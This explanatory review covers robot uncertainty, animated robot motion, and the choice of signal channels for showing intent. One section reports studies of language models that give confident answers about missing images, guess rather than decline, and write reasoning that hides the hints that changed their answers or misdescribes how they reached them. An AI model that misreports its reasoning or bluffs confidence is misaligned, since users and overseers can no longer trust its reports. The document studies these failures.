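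Suppose the instruction is "bring me the cup", and the left cup scores 0.55, the right cup 0.35 and a jug 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.30, both cups qualify, so the robot asks which one to bring. With a cut-off of 0.40, it would bring the left cup without asking.

The cut-off comes from a calibration set, which is made up of scenes for which the researchers know the right answer. Suppose there are 19 such scenes and the target is 85%. The software looks up the score the model gave the *correct* option in each scene. If the three lowest scores are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.30, the cut-off is 0.30. In a new scene of the same kind, the correct option's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It falls below the cut-off only if it lands in one of the bottom three, which has a probability of 3/20, or 15%.

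In general, with N scenes and an accepted failure rate of ε, the software sorts the correct options' scores from highest to lowest and uses the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, that is position 17 of 19.

If the correct option is kept, either the robot carries it out or a person picks it, so the guarantee that the correct option is kept also applies to completing the task. The guarantee holds even if the language model's scores are poor, because poor scores lead to a lower cut-off and more questions. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes and set the cut-off slightly lower than this rule would, which keeps more options, so that there was only a 1% chance of drawing a set of scenes for which the guarantee fails.

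For tasks with several steps, the method treats the whole sequence as one example and uses the lowest score among its correct steps. If the correct steps score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence scores 0.4. The robot can then apply the same cut-off at every step without knowing what comes later.

The researchers tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with targets of 75% and 85% correct plans. They compared it with a simpler method that added up the scores, starting from the highest, until the total reached a threshold. They set that threshold so that both methods would give about the same share of correct plans.

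| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Sorting food | Adds up scores | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Kitchen | Adds up scores | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

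Conformal prediction met the targets with fewer questions, but the questions were still frequent. The arm asked for help at least once in 92% of its sorting trials. GPT-3.5, an older language model, tended to favour the last options on the list. With that model, 87% of the plans for the kitchen tasks were still correct, but the system had to ask for help 86% of the time.

The kitchen results also show that a robot can have the right plan and be unable to carry it out. The robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, mostly for this reason. Asking which bowl to use can resolve the robot's uncertainty, but it doesn't keep the robot from dropping the bowl. Ren and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation, along with its assumption that the description of the scene is correct. If the camera misses the metal bowl, the robot has no reason to ask about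 it.

The guarantee is also an average over all scenes. A robot that is right 85% of the time could make most of its mistakes in the few scenes where they are dangerous. And the guarantee depends on people answering correctly, which they may stop doing if the robot asks them at more than half of its steps.

Improving the scores can reduce the number of questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac have the language model use similar past cases to reason about what might be ambiguous or unsafe in an instruction before conformal prediction sets the cut-off.

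### Language models that answer in text

Ren and colleagues calibrate the model's scores because its own statements about its uncertainty were less reliable. Prompting the model to list the options it considered possible worked worst of all the methods in their simulations. People who use a language model as a chatbot can usually judge its uncertainty only from such statements.

Chatbots do not reliably decline tasks they can't do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which it asked models questions about images but removed the images. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Training can reduce the problem, but training a model to reason better may not be enough. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should decline, for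 example because the answer is unknown or the question rests on a false premise. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers score their models encourages guessing over admitting doubt. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

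A score that counts only correct answers doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By that measure o4-mini scores higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

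Confidence stated as a number can be misleading. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked models very hard questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o got about 3% right, and its stated confidence was typically off by around 90 percentage points. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers selected questions that leading models had gotten wrong.

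The reasons a model gives for an answer may not match what produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints in questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Other Anthropic researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

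These results are for models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But a chatbot's claim that it can't do something will remain harder to check than a robot's. When a robot arm can't lift a cup, an onlooker can see that the cup hasn't moved and try to lift it, even if the robot's software misdiagnoses the cause. A chatbot that writes "I can't open this file" may be right, or it may be repeating a sentence it learned in training even though it can open the file. The user sees the same words either way. One success after rephrasing the request or starting a new conversation would disprove the claim, but repeated failures wouldn't prove it.

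## What do animation techniques add, and do they make robots easier to understand?

Roboticists have borrowed techniques that animators had already used on drawn characters for decades. These techniques can make a robot look thoughtful before it acts or disappointed when it fails, and viewers generally like the result. It is less clear whether viewers also understand the robot better, because most experiments have asked people for their impressions and few have checked whether those impressions were correct.

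### Principles from Disney

In *The Illusion of Life* (1981), the animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston described twelve principles that Disney artists had worked out through practice and taught to newcomers. In 1987, John Lasseter of Pixar applied them to 3-D computer animation. Millions of people have watched films made this way, but Schulz, Torresen and Herstad point out in *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2019) that nobody had verified the principles scientifically.

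Some of them mainly concern drawing. Seven others translate readily into robot movements:

| Principle | In a film | On a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | A character reaches back before throwing a ball | The head turns towards a door before the robot rolls there |
| Follow-through | One action flows into the next without a dead stop | The arm lets go of a cup and eases back instead of freezing |
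| Staging | Viewers could follow the action from a silhouette alone | The arm reaches out beside the body, where people can see it |
| Timing | More frames make a movement slower | The arm lowers a full glass slowly and an empty one quickly |
| Exaggeration | A character's gestures are larger than life | The whole torso leans into a pointing gesture |
| Arcs | Limbs swing along curves | The hand follows a curve to the shelf instead of a straight line |
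| Secondary action | A character puts on a coat while walking out | The head tilts while the arm searches a drawer |

Lasseter argued that everything a character does should look like the result of thought. In the passage that Takayama and colleagues quote, he advises animators to move the eyes or head before the rest of the body, and to start them earlier when the decision is harder. A character who wants to snatch cheese from a mousetrap looks at the cheese for quite a while first. When something surprises the character, the body moves first. A robot choosing between two cups could follow the same rule by looking at its chosen cup before reaching for it, and looking longer if the choice was close.

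The principles help a designer make a movement look purposeful, but they don't determine which purpose viewers will see. An arm that reaches for the right-hand cup in a graceful arc will mislead people if the arc bends to the left. The legibility formula automatically exaggerates the movement away from the other cup, whereas an animator has to notice a misleading arc and correct it by eye.

### Why a robot can't just replay a clip

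A robot with rigid parts can't stretch to twice its length like a cartoon character, and its motors can produce only so much force and speed. Gielniak and Thomaz (2012), in *Enhancing Interaction Through Exaggerated Motion Synthesis*, warn that ignoring these limits can damage the robot. Even a careful animation of a real robot can ignore some of them. Takayama's team animated a PR2 that could raise its torso faster than the real one. They used this movement to express confidence, but it might look sluggish on the actual robot.

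A clip also runs the same way every time, so the robot will miss a cup that is 20 centimetres further to the left than it was in the animation, and it will keep moving if a child leans over the table. Takayama and colleagues could play their animations on a physical PR2, but they considered this somewhat risky for participants because the setup did not yet avoid collisions.

Film animators also choose the camera angle, whereas people may watch a robot from any side. A film audience usually sees each gesture once, but a robot's owner may see the same thoughtful tilt of the head every time the robot loads a plate into the dishwasher.

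As a compromise, an animator can design only the important poses and let software calculate the movements between them. Commercial robots such as Nao, a small humanoid, come with tools for this. Tiago Ribeiro and Ana Paiva, who adapted the Disney principles for robots in *The Illusion of Robotic Life* (2012), define robot animation more broadly in a later paper that Schulz and colleagues quote. They include whatever lets a robot express "identity, emotion and intention during autonomous interaction with human users". By this definition, the animator's job includes deciding how the robot will respond to unscripted events.

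That later work used Adelino, a robot that looks like a snake. Its software uses inverse kinematics to find joint angles that point the head at a target while the rest of the body keeps an expressive posture. In a test with 42 people, Adelino's movements showed players of a word game how close their guesses were. The right movement depended on what the player had just said, so a finished animation clip could not have done this.

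### Exaggeration and anticipation by formula

Gielniak and Thomaz wanted a robot to exaggerate any movement on the spot, without an animator. Their software does this in five steps:

1. It takes the torque, or turning force, at every joint throughout the original movement.
2. It breaks the movement down into patterns of joints that work together. Each pattern gets a number, λ, which measures how much its torque varies.
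3. It finds the largest gap between these numbers. The patterns above the gap make up the main movement, and those below it are incidental.
4. It increases each λ above the gap and reduces each one below it, by raising them to the power α or −α, whichever has the right effect.
5. It combines the patterns again and sends the new torques to the motors.

Suppose lifting the arm has a λ of 4 and a slight sway of the torso has a λ of 0.5. With an α of 2, they become 16 and 0.25, so the ratio between them grows from 8 to 64. The arm movement now stands out because it is larger and because there is less going on around it. (The printed formula for the last step doesn't yield a series of torques over time, so it seems to leave out part of the calculation.)

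The software limits α to the value at which the first motor reaches its maximum torque, so a single joint determines how expressive the whole body can be.

Gielniak and Thomaz tested the method with Simon, a humanoid robot that acted out a fable about grapes while a narrator told the story. Of 54 participants, some saw 13 exaggerated gestures, some saw the 13 original ones, and the rest saw about half of each. They then filled in six missing words from the story. Averaged over the six questions, they got 81% right when an exaggerated gesture had accompanied the words and 53% when an original one had. The researchers report no significance test for this difference.

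Another 68 people watched the same performance while a camera system tracked their eyes. They spent more time looking at the parts of the body that the software had exaggerated most. Afterwards, they adjusted a virtual Simon's exaggeration on a scale where 1 was the most its motors could produce. On average, they chose 0.15 for the most robot-like movement, 0.43 for the most human-like and 0.89 for the most cartoon-like. The setting they liked best averaged 0.73, so they preferred more exaggeration than in the most human-like movement, but less than the maximum.

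These results show that exaggeration attracts attention and may help people remember a story. But the narrator was telling people what the robot was doing, so we can't conclude that exaggeration helps them work it out for themselves.

An earlier paper, *Anticipation in Robot Motion* (2011), addresses that question more directly. Instead of adding a generic wind-up, Gielniak and Thomaz used software to find the moment in a gesture that best reveals its meaning, such as the raised palm in a signal to stop, and move it earlier. They report that people then recognised the gesture sooner.

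### Forethought and reaction

Takayama and colleagues tested whether a robot is more readable when it shows thought before an action and responds to the outcome. Doug Dooley, a Pixar animator and co-author of the paper, animated a PR2 robot doing four tasks: opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering a person into a room, and asking someone to plug it in.

In the version with forethought, the robot looked where it was about to turn, moved slightly towards or away from people and objects, and raised or lowered its torso a little. In the version with reactions, it showed happiness after a success, for example by rolling away briskly, and disappointment after a failure, for example by slumping off slowly. The plain versions kept only the movements needed for the task and copied the real PR2 as far as possible.

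The researchers recruited 273 people through local mailing lists and Mechanical Turk. Each person was in one of four groups, which saw forethought, reactions, both or neither. Everyone first watched four clips that stopped before the main action, described what the robot was trying to do, and rated how sure they were. They then watched four clips of the outcomes, two showing success and two showing failure. After every clip, they rated the robot on seven qualities. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

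| | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of forethought on viewers' sureness | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| Effect of forethought on appeal | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| Effect of forethought on approachability | 4.54 | 5.05 |
| Effect of a reaction on smartness | 3.86 | 4.72 |

"Smartness" is the average of the ratings for intelligence and competence, which rose and fell together. All four differences were significant. (The printed degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted each person's four answers as if four people had given them, so the p-values are probably too small.)

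Forethought made viewers more confident about what the robot was trying to do, but not significantly better at saying what it was (p = 0.37). This is a safety concern because a person who is wrong about where a robot is going may walk into its path if they feel sure, instead of waiting and watching.

However, the experiment doesn't show that this happened to anyone. The paper doesn't report whether the extra confidence came from viewers who were right or wrong. If it came mainly from those who were right, forethought would have made viewers' confidence a better indicator of whether they were right.

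The measure of correctness was also crude. The researchers looked for either of two verbs in each description, such as "serve" or "deliver" for the drink. A viewer who correctly wrote that the robot was bringing someone a drink would have been marked wrong. By this measure, 84% of viewers were right about the door, 78% about the plug, 64% about the drink and 29% about the ushering. These differences between tasks were much larger than any effect of forethought. As the researchers note, a scene that contains only a robot, a person and a door strongly suggests that something will happen with the door.

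Viewers could also replay the clips as often as they liked. Anticipation is supposed to help people recognise an action early, which a test without a time limit can't measure. Takayama and colleagues concluded that future studies should show each clip only once and measure how quickly and confidently viewers understand it. The experiments on legible motion used this kind of timed test.

Some of the forethought may also have been too general to reveal a goal. A glance at the door makes the door a more likely goal, but a small lift of the torso before every task doesn't make any one goal more likely, although it may make the robot look more decided. Dooley's forethought combined both kinds of cue, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

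Even a generic movement could show people that a robot is about to start. The researchers' original concern was that colleagues had mistaken robots that were planning for idle ones. But the researchers didn't ask viewers whether the robot looked busy. They asked what viewers would do next in the place of the person in the clip, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Forethought had no significant effect on how safe the robot seemed.

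### What a reaction to failure tells people

Showing a suitable emotional reaction to the outcome raised viewers' ratings of the robot's smartness by 0.86 points, about as much as succeeding at the task did (0.88 points).

Takayama and colleagues conclude that a reaction makes a robot seem smarter even when it fails. They may well be right, but their figures combine successes and failures, and they don't report a separate test for failures. Showing happiness after a success could account for more of the improvement than showing disappointment after a failure.

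The higher rating may also be partly justified. If a robot drops a drink and rolls away without reacting, a viewer can't tell whether it has detected the accident. If it slumps, it has apparently distinguished failure from success, which takes some competence and means it might try again or call for help. The reaction gives people information about what the robot has registered, even if it doesn't make the robot better at carrying drinks.

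This holds only if the reaction depends on what the robot's sensors detect. Dooley knew how each animated scene ended, but a real robot has to detect the outcome. If its software wrongly records a delivery as complete, the robot will celebrate even after a spill. Takayama and colleagues propose that the program that tracks the robot's goals should also trigger its reactions. An onlooker who sees the robot celebrate at the wrong moment can then at least tell that the program has recorded the wrong outcome.

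### What 27 studies add up to

Schulz and colleagues searched two databases in June 2018 for experiments in which robots used animation techniques. They found 27 articles, with at least 1,180 participants in total, and concluded that the techniques improve people's opinions of robots and help people understand what robots intend to do. The studies support the claim about opinions better than the claim about intentions.

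Nine of the articles were about recognising a robot's emotions. When people had to choose from a list, they picked the intended emotion far more often than chance, especially happiness and sadness, but they often mistook disgust for anger. This tests understanding, since there was a right answer. But it has limited relevance to robots that do practical tasks, because knowing that a robot looks sad doesn't tell anyone which cup it will take. People may also notice these signals less when they most need them. In a study with 96 people, those under stress perceived less emotion in a robot's movements.

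Only two of the 27 articles used anticipation. One was Takayama's, and the review reports that anticipation made the robot seem more appealing and smarter, but leaves out the result that viewers became no better at identifying the robot's intention. The other was about Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba with jazz musicians. Shimon visibly raises a mallet and moves it towards the next note, which helps the other players come in on time. This movement is useful because it is a necessary part of playing the note and shows which note is coming.

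The review's other evidence on intentions is weaker than it appears. In their experiment with the robot Simon, Gielniak and Thomaz tracked where people were looking and considered the robot's gaze irrelevant, but Schulz and colleagues write that exaggerated movement made it easier for people to predict where Simon was looking. The only data the review lists for Alpha, a museum guide robot, are ratings of how human-like it was, but Schulz and colleagues write that Alpha pointed more clearly because its arms moved in arcs.

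The 27 articles don't include *Anticipation in Robot Motion*, and Schulz and colleagues mention that their search missed a study of flying robots that used arcs, anticipation and gradual changes of speed. None of the articles used staging or timing as a principle in its own right, although both seem well suited to a robot that people watch from across a room. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, so they don't show whether an expressive movement that people like at first will irritate them after they have owned the robot for a month.

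### The lamp that looks before it moves

Hu and colleagues, who built the robot that looks like a desk lamp, describe the designer's choice as a sum:

total value = F + γE

F is how well a movement does its job, E is how well it expresses things such as attention, intention and emotion, and γ is how much weight expression gets. A purely functional robot has a γ of zero. With a larger γ, the lamp might glance at a book before lighting it, nod, or lean towards what a person is doing.

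Animators and robotics researchers designed the lamp's movements by hand and recorded them in advance, so the lamp didn't calculate E. Hu and colleagues leave generating movements with software to future work. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that γ can vary with the task and the user.

The results support varying the lamp's expressiveness by task. In three social scenes, where the lamp chatted, played music or reminded a person to drink water, the expressive version scored significantly higher on all six measures, including intelligence and sense of connection. Its advantage was smaller when the lamp worked as a tool, for example to light an object for a photograph or project instructions.

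But the social scenes were also an easier test. While playing music, the functional lamp stood still and the expressive one danced. In conversation, the functional lamp only spoke, and one viewer found its motionless stare "kinda creepy". These two scenes compared movement with no movement, while the practical ones compared two ways of moving. When the expressive lamp reminded someone to drink, it also pushed the cup towards them, which is useful as well as expressive.

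The paper gives a t-value of 19.85 for the overall difference between the versions. This is roughly the value obtained by treating all 756 ratings of each version as independent, but they came from only 21 people, so it overstates the evidence. The difference itself is large, at 27 points out of 100.

None of the six measures tested whether viewers understood the lamp, so the only evidence comes from their comments, some of which were encouraging. When the lamp looked back at someone who had just gestured to it, several viewers took this as a sign that it was paying attention to the instruction, as the designers had intended. Other viewers found the expressive lamp less "predictable" or less "steady" in the photography scene, and one wanted only the movements the task required.

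One viewer thought the lamp was only pretending to look at some notes, because they believed its head had no camera. It did have one, and the movement accurately showed where the robot could see. People could also make the opposite mistake. If a lamp without a camera made the same movement, they might believe that it saw them.

People's backgrounds also affected their ratings. Roboticists and people with experience in expressive design, such as animators, gave lower scores than others, and older participants liked the expressive lamp less than younger ones did. Every group still preferred it to the functional lamp. Companies that test such robots on their own young staff may therefore overestimate how much their customers will like them.

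### Likeable mistakes and costly ones

People sometimes like a robot better when it makes mistakes. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Mirnig and colleagues had a humanoid robot ask people questions and give them Lego tasks. Participants whose robot made errors liked it significantly more than those whose robot was flawless, but the two groups' ratings of its intelligence didn't differ significantly. In an earlier study led by Mirnig, included in Schulz and colleagues' review, a robot became more likeable when it laughed at itself after falling over.

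People don't necessarily trust such a robot. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an expressive robot starts to behave badly. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper used the same script with everyone, but it made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men and stayed still with the rest.

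Each man had three sessions with Pepper. In each, they chatted for four minutes and then made decisions together. The man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, wandered off the subject and defended its choices with bad logic.

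The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and influence by how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding, in saliva samples and tracked activity in the front of the brain with a forehead sensor.

Pepper's influence fell by more than half once it started making mistakes, and trust fell sharply too. With the expressive robot, participants showed more activity in brain regions used to judge others' intentions, and these regions worked together more closely. Participants with higher oxytocin during the expressive robot's errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. The researchers suggest that the hormone acted as a warning signal and that people treated the errors as bad manners rather than technical faults.

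Accounts of the experiment differ on whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust declined "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive robot. The journal abstract also says that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging. But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), written by four of the researchers, says that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness instead changed how the brain responded to the errors. Drexel University similarly reports a sharp drop in trust for both robots, but adds that lower trust affected people's decisions only with the expressive one.

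The link from brain to hormone to trust is tentative. The researchers call that analysis exploratory, and the errors came in the last session, when participants may also have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues did check the pattern with the order balanced, and found small effects in the same direction. The participants were all young men who met only one model of robot.

The loss of influence isn't necessarily bad. In the third session, Pepper gave poor reasons for its advice, so a sensible listener *should* have taken less of it. De Visser, one of the researchers, argues that trust should match what a system can do instead of being as high as possible. If expressive behaviour helps people notice sooner that a robot has become unreliable, it could protect them, even though it would hurt the robot's reputation. The experiment can't show whether it does, because it didn't include good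 advice delivered rudely or bad advice delivered politely.

The Pepper study is also weak evidence about how people judge a robot that breaks a cup. Pepper's mistakes were breaches of conversational rules, which people may well judge socially whether a person or a robot commits them. Mirnig's study used a different kind of robot and different tasks, and it measured how much people liked the robot. Both findings can therefore be true, since people may grow fond of a clumsy robot and still stop taking its advice.

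### Does charm replace understanding?

A sceptic could argue from these experiments that animation makes robots pleasant and viewers confident, and that neither helps anyone predict what a robot will do. Takayama's viewers became more confident but not measurably more accurate. Hu's viewers liked the lamp better, but nobody tested what they had understood. A company that sells robots has good reason to be satisfied with these results, because liking and confidence sell products, but a person standing next to the robot has less.

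Designers can answer that these experiments were poor tests of readability because, as Takayama and colleagues say, the scenes were too clear and the viewing time was unlimited. They can also argue that it is useful for people to like a robot. One of Hu's viewers said they might have found the lamp's reminder to drink water annoying if the lamp hadn't been playful. Exaggerated movements also help because people's eyes follow them, and a signal works only if someone is looking.

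This is a reason to use animation, but it doesn't show that a given movement informs people. A movement can only do that if it depends on something they need to know. In the attempts that Kwon and colleagues designed, for example, the direction of the elbow's movement depended on what the hand was trying to do. If the robot had raised its elbow in the same way for every failure, it might have been just as endearing, but viewers could not have told whether it was trying to push or lift.

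Designers can apply the same check to any expressive movement by asking whether it would look different if the robot had another goal or the task had gone another way. A glance towards the left cup passes if the robot would have glanced at the right cup when aiming for that one, and a slump after a failure passes if the robot doesn't slump after a success. A cheerful wiggle doesn't pass if the robot does it before every task, although it may still be worth keeping to warn people that the robot is about to move.

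The same check applies to how much the robot moves. If it tilts its head when it is unsure, but also at random to seem lively, people have to guess which tilts matter and will probably stop paying attention to them. Several of Hu's viewers disliked a lamp that moved all the time, and one thought that movements for no apparent reason suggested "a lack of attention on the robot's part".

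## Should a robot signal by movement, lights, text or speech?

If a robot tilts its head when it is unsure, people have to work out what the tilt means. If it shows "Which cup?" on a screen, anyone who can see the screen and read English will understand. Every type of signal works only under certain conditions, so the one that works best in a laboratory may fail in a warehouse.

### What each channel asks of people

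People have to see a robot's body to read its movement, and they have to infer what the movement means. Lights are easy to notice from a distance, but people have to know what each colour or pattern means. Text and speech require a shared language, and people have to be close enough to read the text or somewhere quiet enough to hear the speech. A projector can show everyone nearby the robot's path on the floor, if the floor is clear and not too bright. A headset can show the path in mid-air, and a wristband can vibrate in a noisy hall, but these signals reach only the people wearing the devices.

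*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers that described 172 signals. The robot or a device attached to it gave 114 of them. Another 50 came from something the person wore or held, and only 8 from the surroundings, such as a screen on a parts bin. Just over half were about what the robot would do next. The others drew attention to the robot, showed its state, or asked for help with a task such as opening a door. The review is about movement, so it doesn't cover how a robot can explain its objective.

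Some signals, such as an arrow on the floor, mark a place directly, while a message like "moving to bin 3" leaves people to find bin 3 themselves. Pascher and colleagues think this extra step may make such messages less intuitive, but they knew of no study comparing the two. They suspect that designers often choose a channel because the technology is available.

Where the signal appears also matters. Pascher and colleagues cite a study in which LeMasurier and colleagues tested ways for a humanoid robot to show that it is about to move. An LED bracelet close to the work area was the most noticeable and least confusing signal. Such a signal could help with robot arms that sit still while they plan and then start abruptly.

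### Four channels on one robot

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared movement, lights, text and speech on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They filmed 78 clips of about ten seconds each in four situations: the robot met a pedestrian at a crossing, turned, passed someone, or started moving. To signal by movement, Spot leaned or pointed its arm in the direction it was about to turn, stretched forwards before advancing, and bowed, crouched or sat to give way. The text and speech used the same short phrases, such as "turning left".

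The researchers recruited 210 people online and showed each ten clips. After each clip, they asked participants to predict the robot's next action from six options, then rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

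People who saw no signal did no better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six options, yet their average confidence was about 4.7. Body movement tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to about 4.2. This is safer for a pedestrian than the effect of forethought in Takayama's experiment, which raised viewers' confidence without measurably improving their accuracy. With text or speech, confidence rose above 5.5. Trust was also highest with these two channels, but the differences in trust were not significant.

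The comparison favours text and speech in several ways. When the display read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left", people had little to interpret. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, so it was easier to read than it would be for someone several metres away or behind the robot. Viewers at home had no traffic noise and nothing to do but watch. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may overestimate how well explicit signals work.

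Movement probably had more room to improve. The researchers based the postures on earlier work in animation and robotics, but did not optimise them with an observer model, as research on legible motion does. The 44% therefore applies to these particular postures, and better ones might narrow the gap. Movement would still have to improve a great deal to match text that people can read easily.

### The same signals in a museum

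Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested how much better a robot's signals seem in online videos than in person. They used a wheeled robot that signalled either with a strip of LEDs or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which used gaze, gestures and speech. They showed videos of the signals to 97 people online, then had 139 visitors to a Munich science museum watch the real robot in groups of 5 to 30.

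Averaged over all the messages and both kinds of signal, 65% of answers were correct online and 35% in the museum. Accuracy fell more for the LEDs than for the humanoid. Some of the overall drop may be unrelated to the robot's physical presence, because people online could replay the videos, whereas museum visitors saw each signal once and from different angles.

With the two settings combined, 77% of people understood the humanoid when it announced a turn, but only 33% understood the yellow light sweeping along the strip. A red light did much better. 77% of people recognised it as an error, compared with 91% for the humanoid. Most people already associate red with something being wrong, but they don't seem to read a sweeping light on a robot the way they read a car's indicator.

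To signal that an obstacle was blocking the robot's way, the humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it, whereas the LEDs pulsed red, just as they did for an internal error. The light did better under the researchers' scoring, with 77% of people giving the expected answer, "an error occurred", compared with 54% for the humanoid with speech and 28% for the humanoid without it. But none of the answer options mentioned an obstacle or a request for help, so someone who heard the request and answered that the robot "tried to get attention" was marked wrong despite understanding much of the message. People who saw only the red light could not have known whether to move an obstacle or call a technician.

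A sweeping light may work once people have learned what it means. In *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019), people walked towards a robot in a narrow hallway. When they were four metres away, the robot signalled which side it would take, using either a blinking LED strip or an animated head that turned on a screen. It then moved to its left, against the local custom, too late for people to react to the movement itself. All 11 people who saw the LEDs got in its way, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head turn.

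The head was probably easier to notice because it was on a 21.5-inch monitor, which may explain part of the difference. But an earlier study by the same laboratory found that people understood the LEDs if they had first seen the robot make one turn with the signal on. A warehouse can easily arrange this for its staff, but a delivery robot passes strangers on the pavement all day, and they may not have seen it turn before.

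### When signals agree or conflict

In Cohen's experiment, adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not make people more accurate than text or speech alone. Bayes' rule suggests why. As an invented example, suppose a viewer thinks left and right turns are equally likely. A robot that will turn left is 9 times as likely to display "turning left" as one that will turn right, and 3 times as likely to lean left. The text alone raises the probability of a left turn to 90%. If the two signals are independent evidence, the lean triples the odds to 27 to 1 but raises the probability only to 96%.

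A second channel is more useful when people might miss the first. If a passer-by has a 30% chance of missing the text and an independent 30% chance of missing the speech, they have a 9% chance of missing both. Cohen's viewers were watching and listening closely, so the experiment could not show much of this benefit.

Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, tested a combination of movement and vibration signals with 12 people who crossed paths with a wheeled robot. Participants wore a wristband that gave one long vibration if the robot would go first and three short ones if it would give way. The robot's software predicted how people would respond to its movement and to the vibrations, then chose both to save time and effort. It penalized each vibration, so it usually left the wristband silent when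 it was already obvious who would reach the crossing first.

Each person walked with three versions of the robot. One used movement and the wristband, another used the same kind of planning without the wristband, and the third only avoided collisions.

| | Movement and wristband | Movement | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossed in front when the robot meant to give way | 94% | 72% | 33% |
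| Person crossed in front when the robot meant to go first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

(In the text, Che and colleagues give 92% and 9% for the wristband.)

Movement alone helped people see that the robot would give way, because the robot slowed down early. It did much less to show that the robot would go first, perhaps because a robot that keeps its speed might still slow down later. Adding the wristband resolved this doubt. The experiment didn't test the wristband without the planned movement, so it doesn't show whether the movement still helped. Participants also had two advantages that a visitor wouldn't have. They had practised the vibration patterns, and after each of the first ten crossings with each version, the researchers told them what the robot had intended.

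If signals conflict, people have to decide which one to believe. In the invented example, the robot displays "turning left" but leans to the right, which lowers the probability of a left turn from 90% to 75%. Cohen's viewers became less confident when signals conflicted, especially when Spot's body contradicted an explicit signal. Cohen and colleagues conclude that conflicts mattered less than expected, because viewers were still at least as confident as those who saw no signal. This is not very reassuring, because people who saw no signal were fairly confident and mostly wrong. A robot that contradicts itself should make people less sure, so that they keep their distance.

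Conflicting signals can make people get in each other's way. Before their robot experiment, Hart and colleagues had two researchers walk straight towards other people in a busy university hallway, looking either where they were about to go or the opposite way. When the researchers looked the wrong way, 49% of 73 encounters led to a collision, a brush or a last-moment sidestep, compared with 30% of 43 when they looked the right way.

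A robot is likely to send conflicting signals when it changes its plan and one channel updates late. Che's model predicts that if the wristband wrongly indicated that the robot would go first, the person would believe it initially and change their mind as the robot slowed down. By then the person may have stopped too, leaving both waiting. To prevent this, the same part of the software should control all the signals and switch off any that no longer match the plan.

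### Paths on the floor and in headsets

A projected path shows people where the robot will go without relying on a code or a shared language. Pascher and colleagues describe one test in which people found arrows on the floor easier to understand and more socially acceptable than flashing lights. In another, projections from a robotic forklift let people choose safer walking paths and come closer without triggering the forklift's safety stop. The design of the projection also matters. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) cites a comparison in which people generally preferred plain arrows to lines or blinking arrows.

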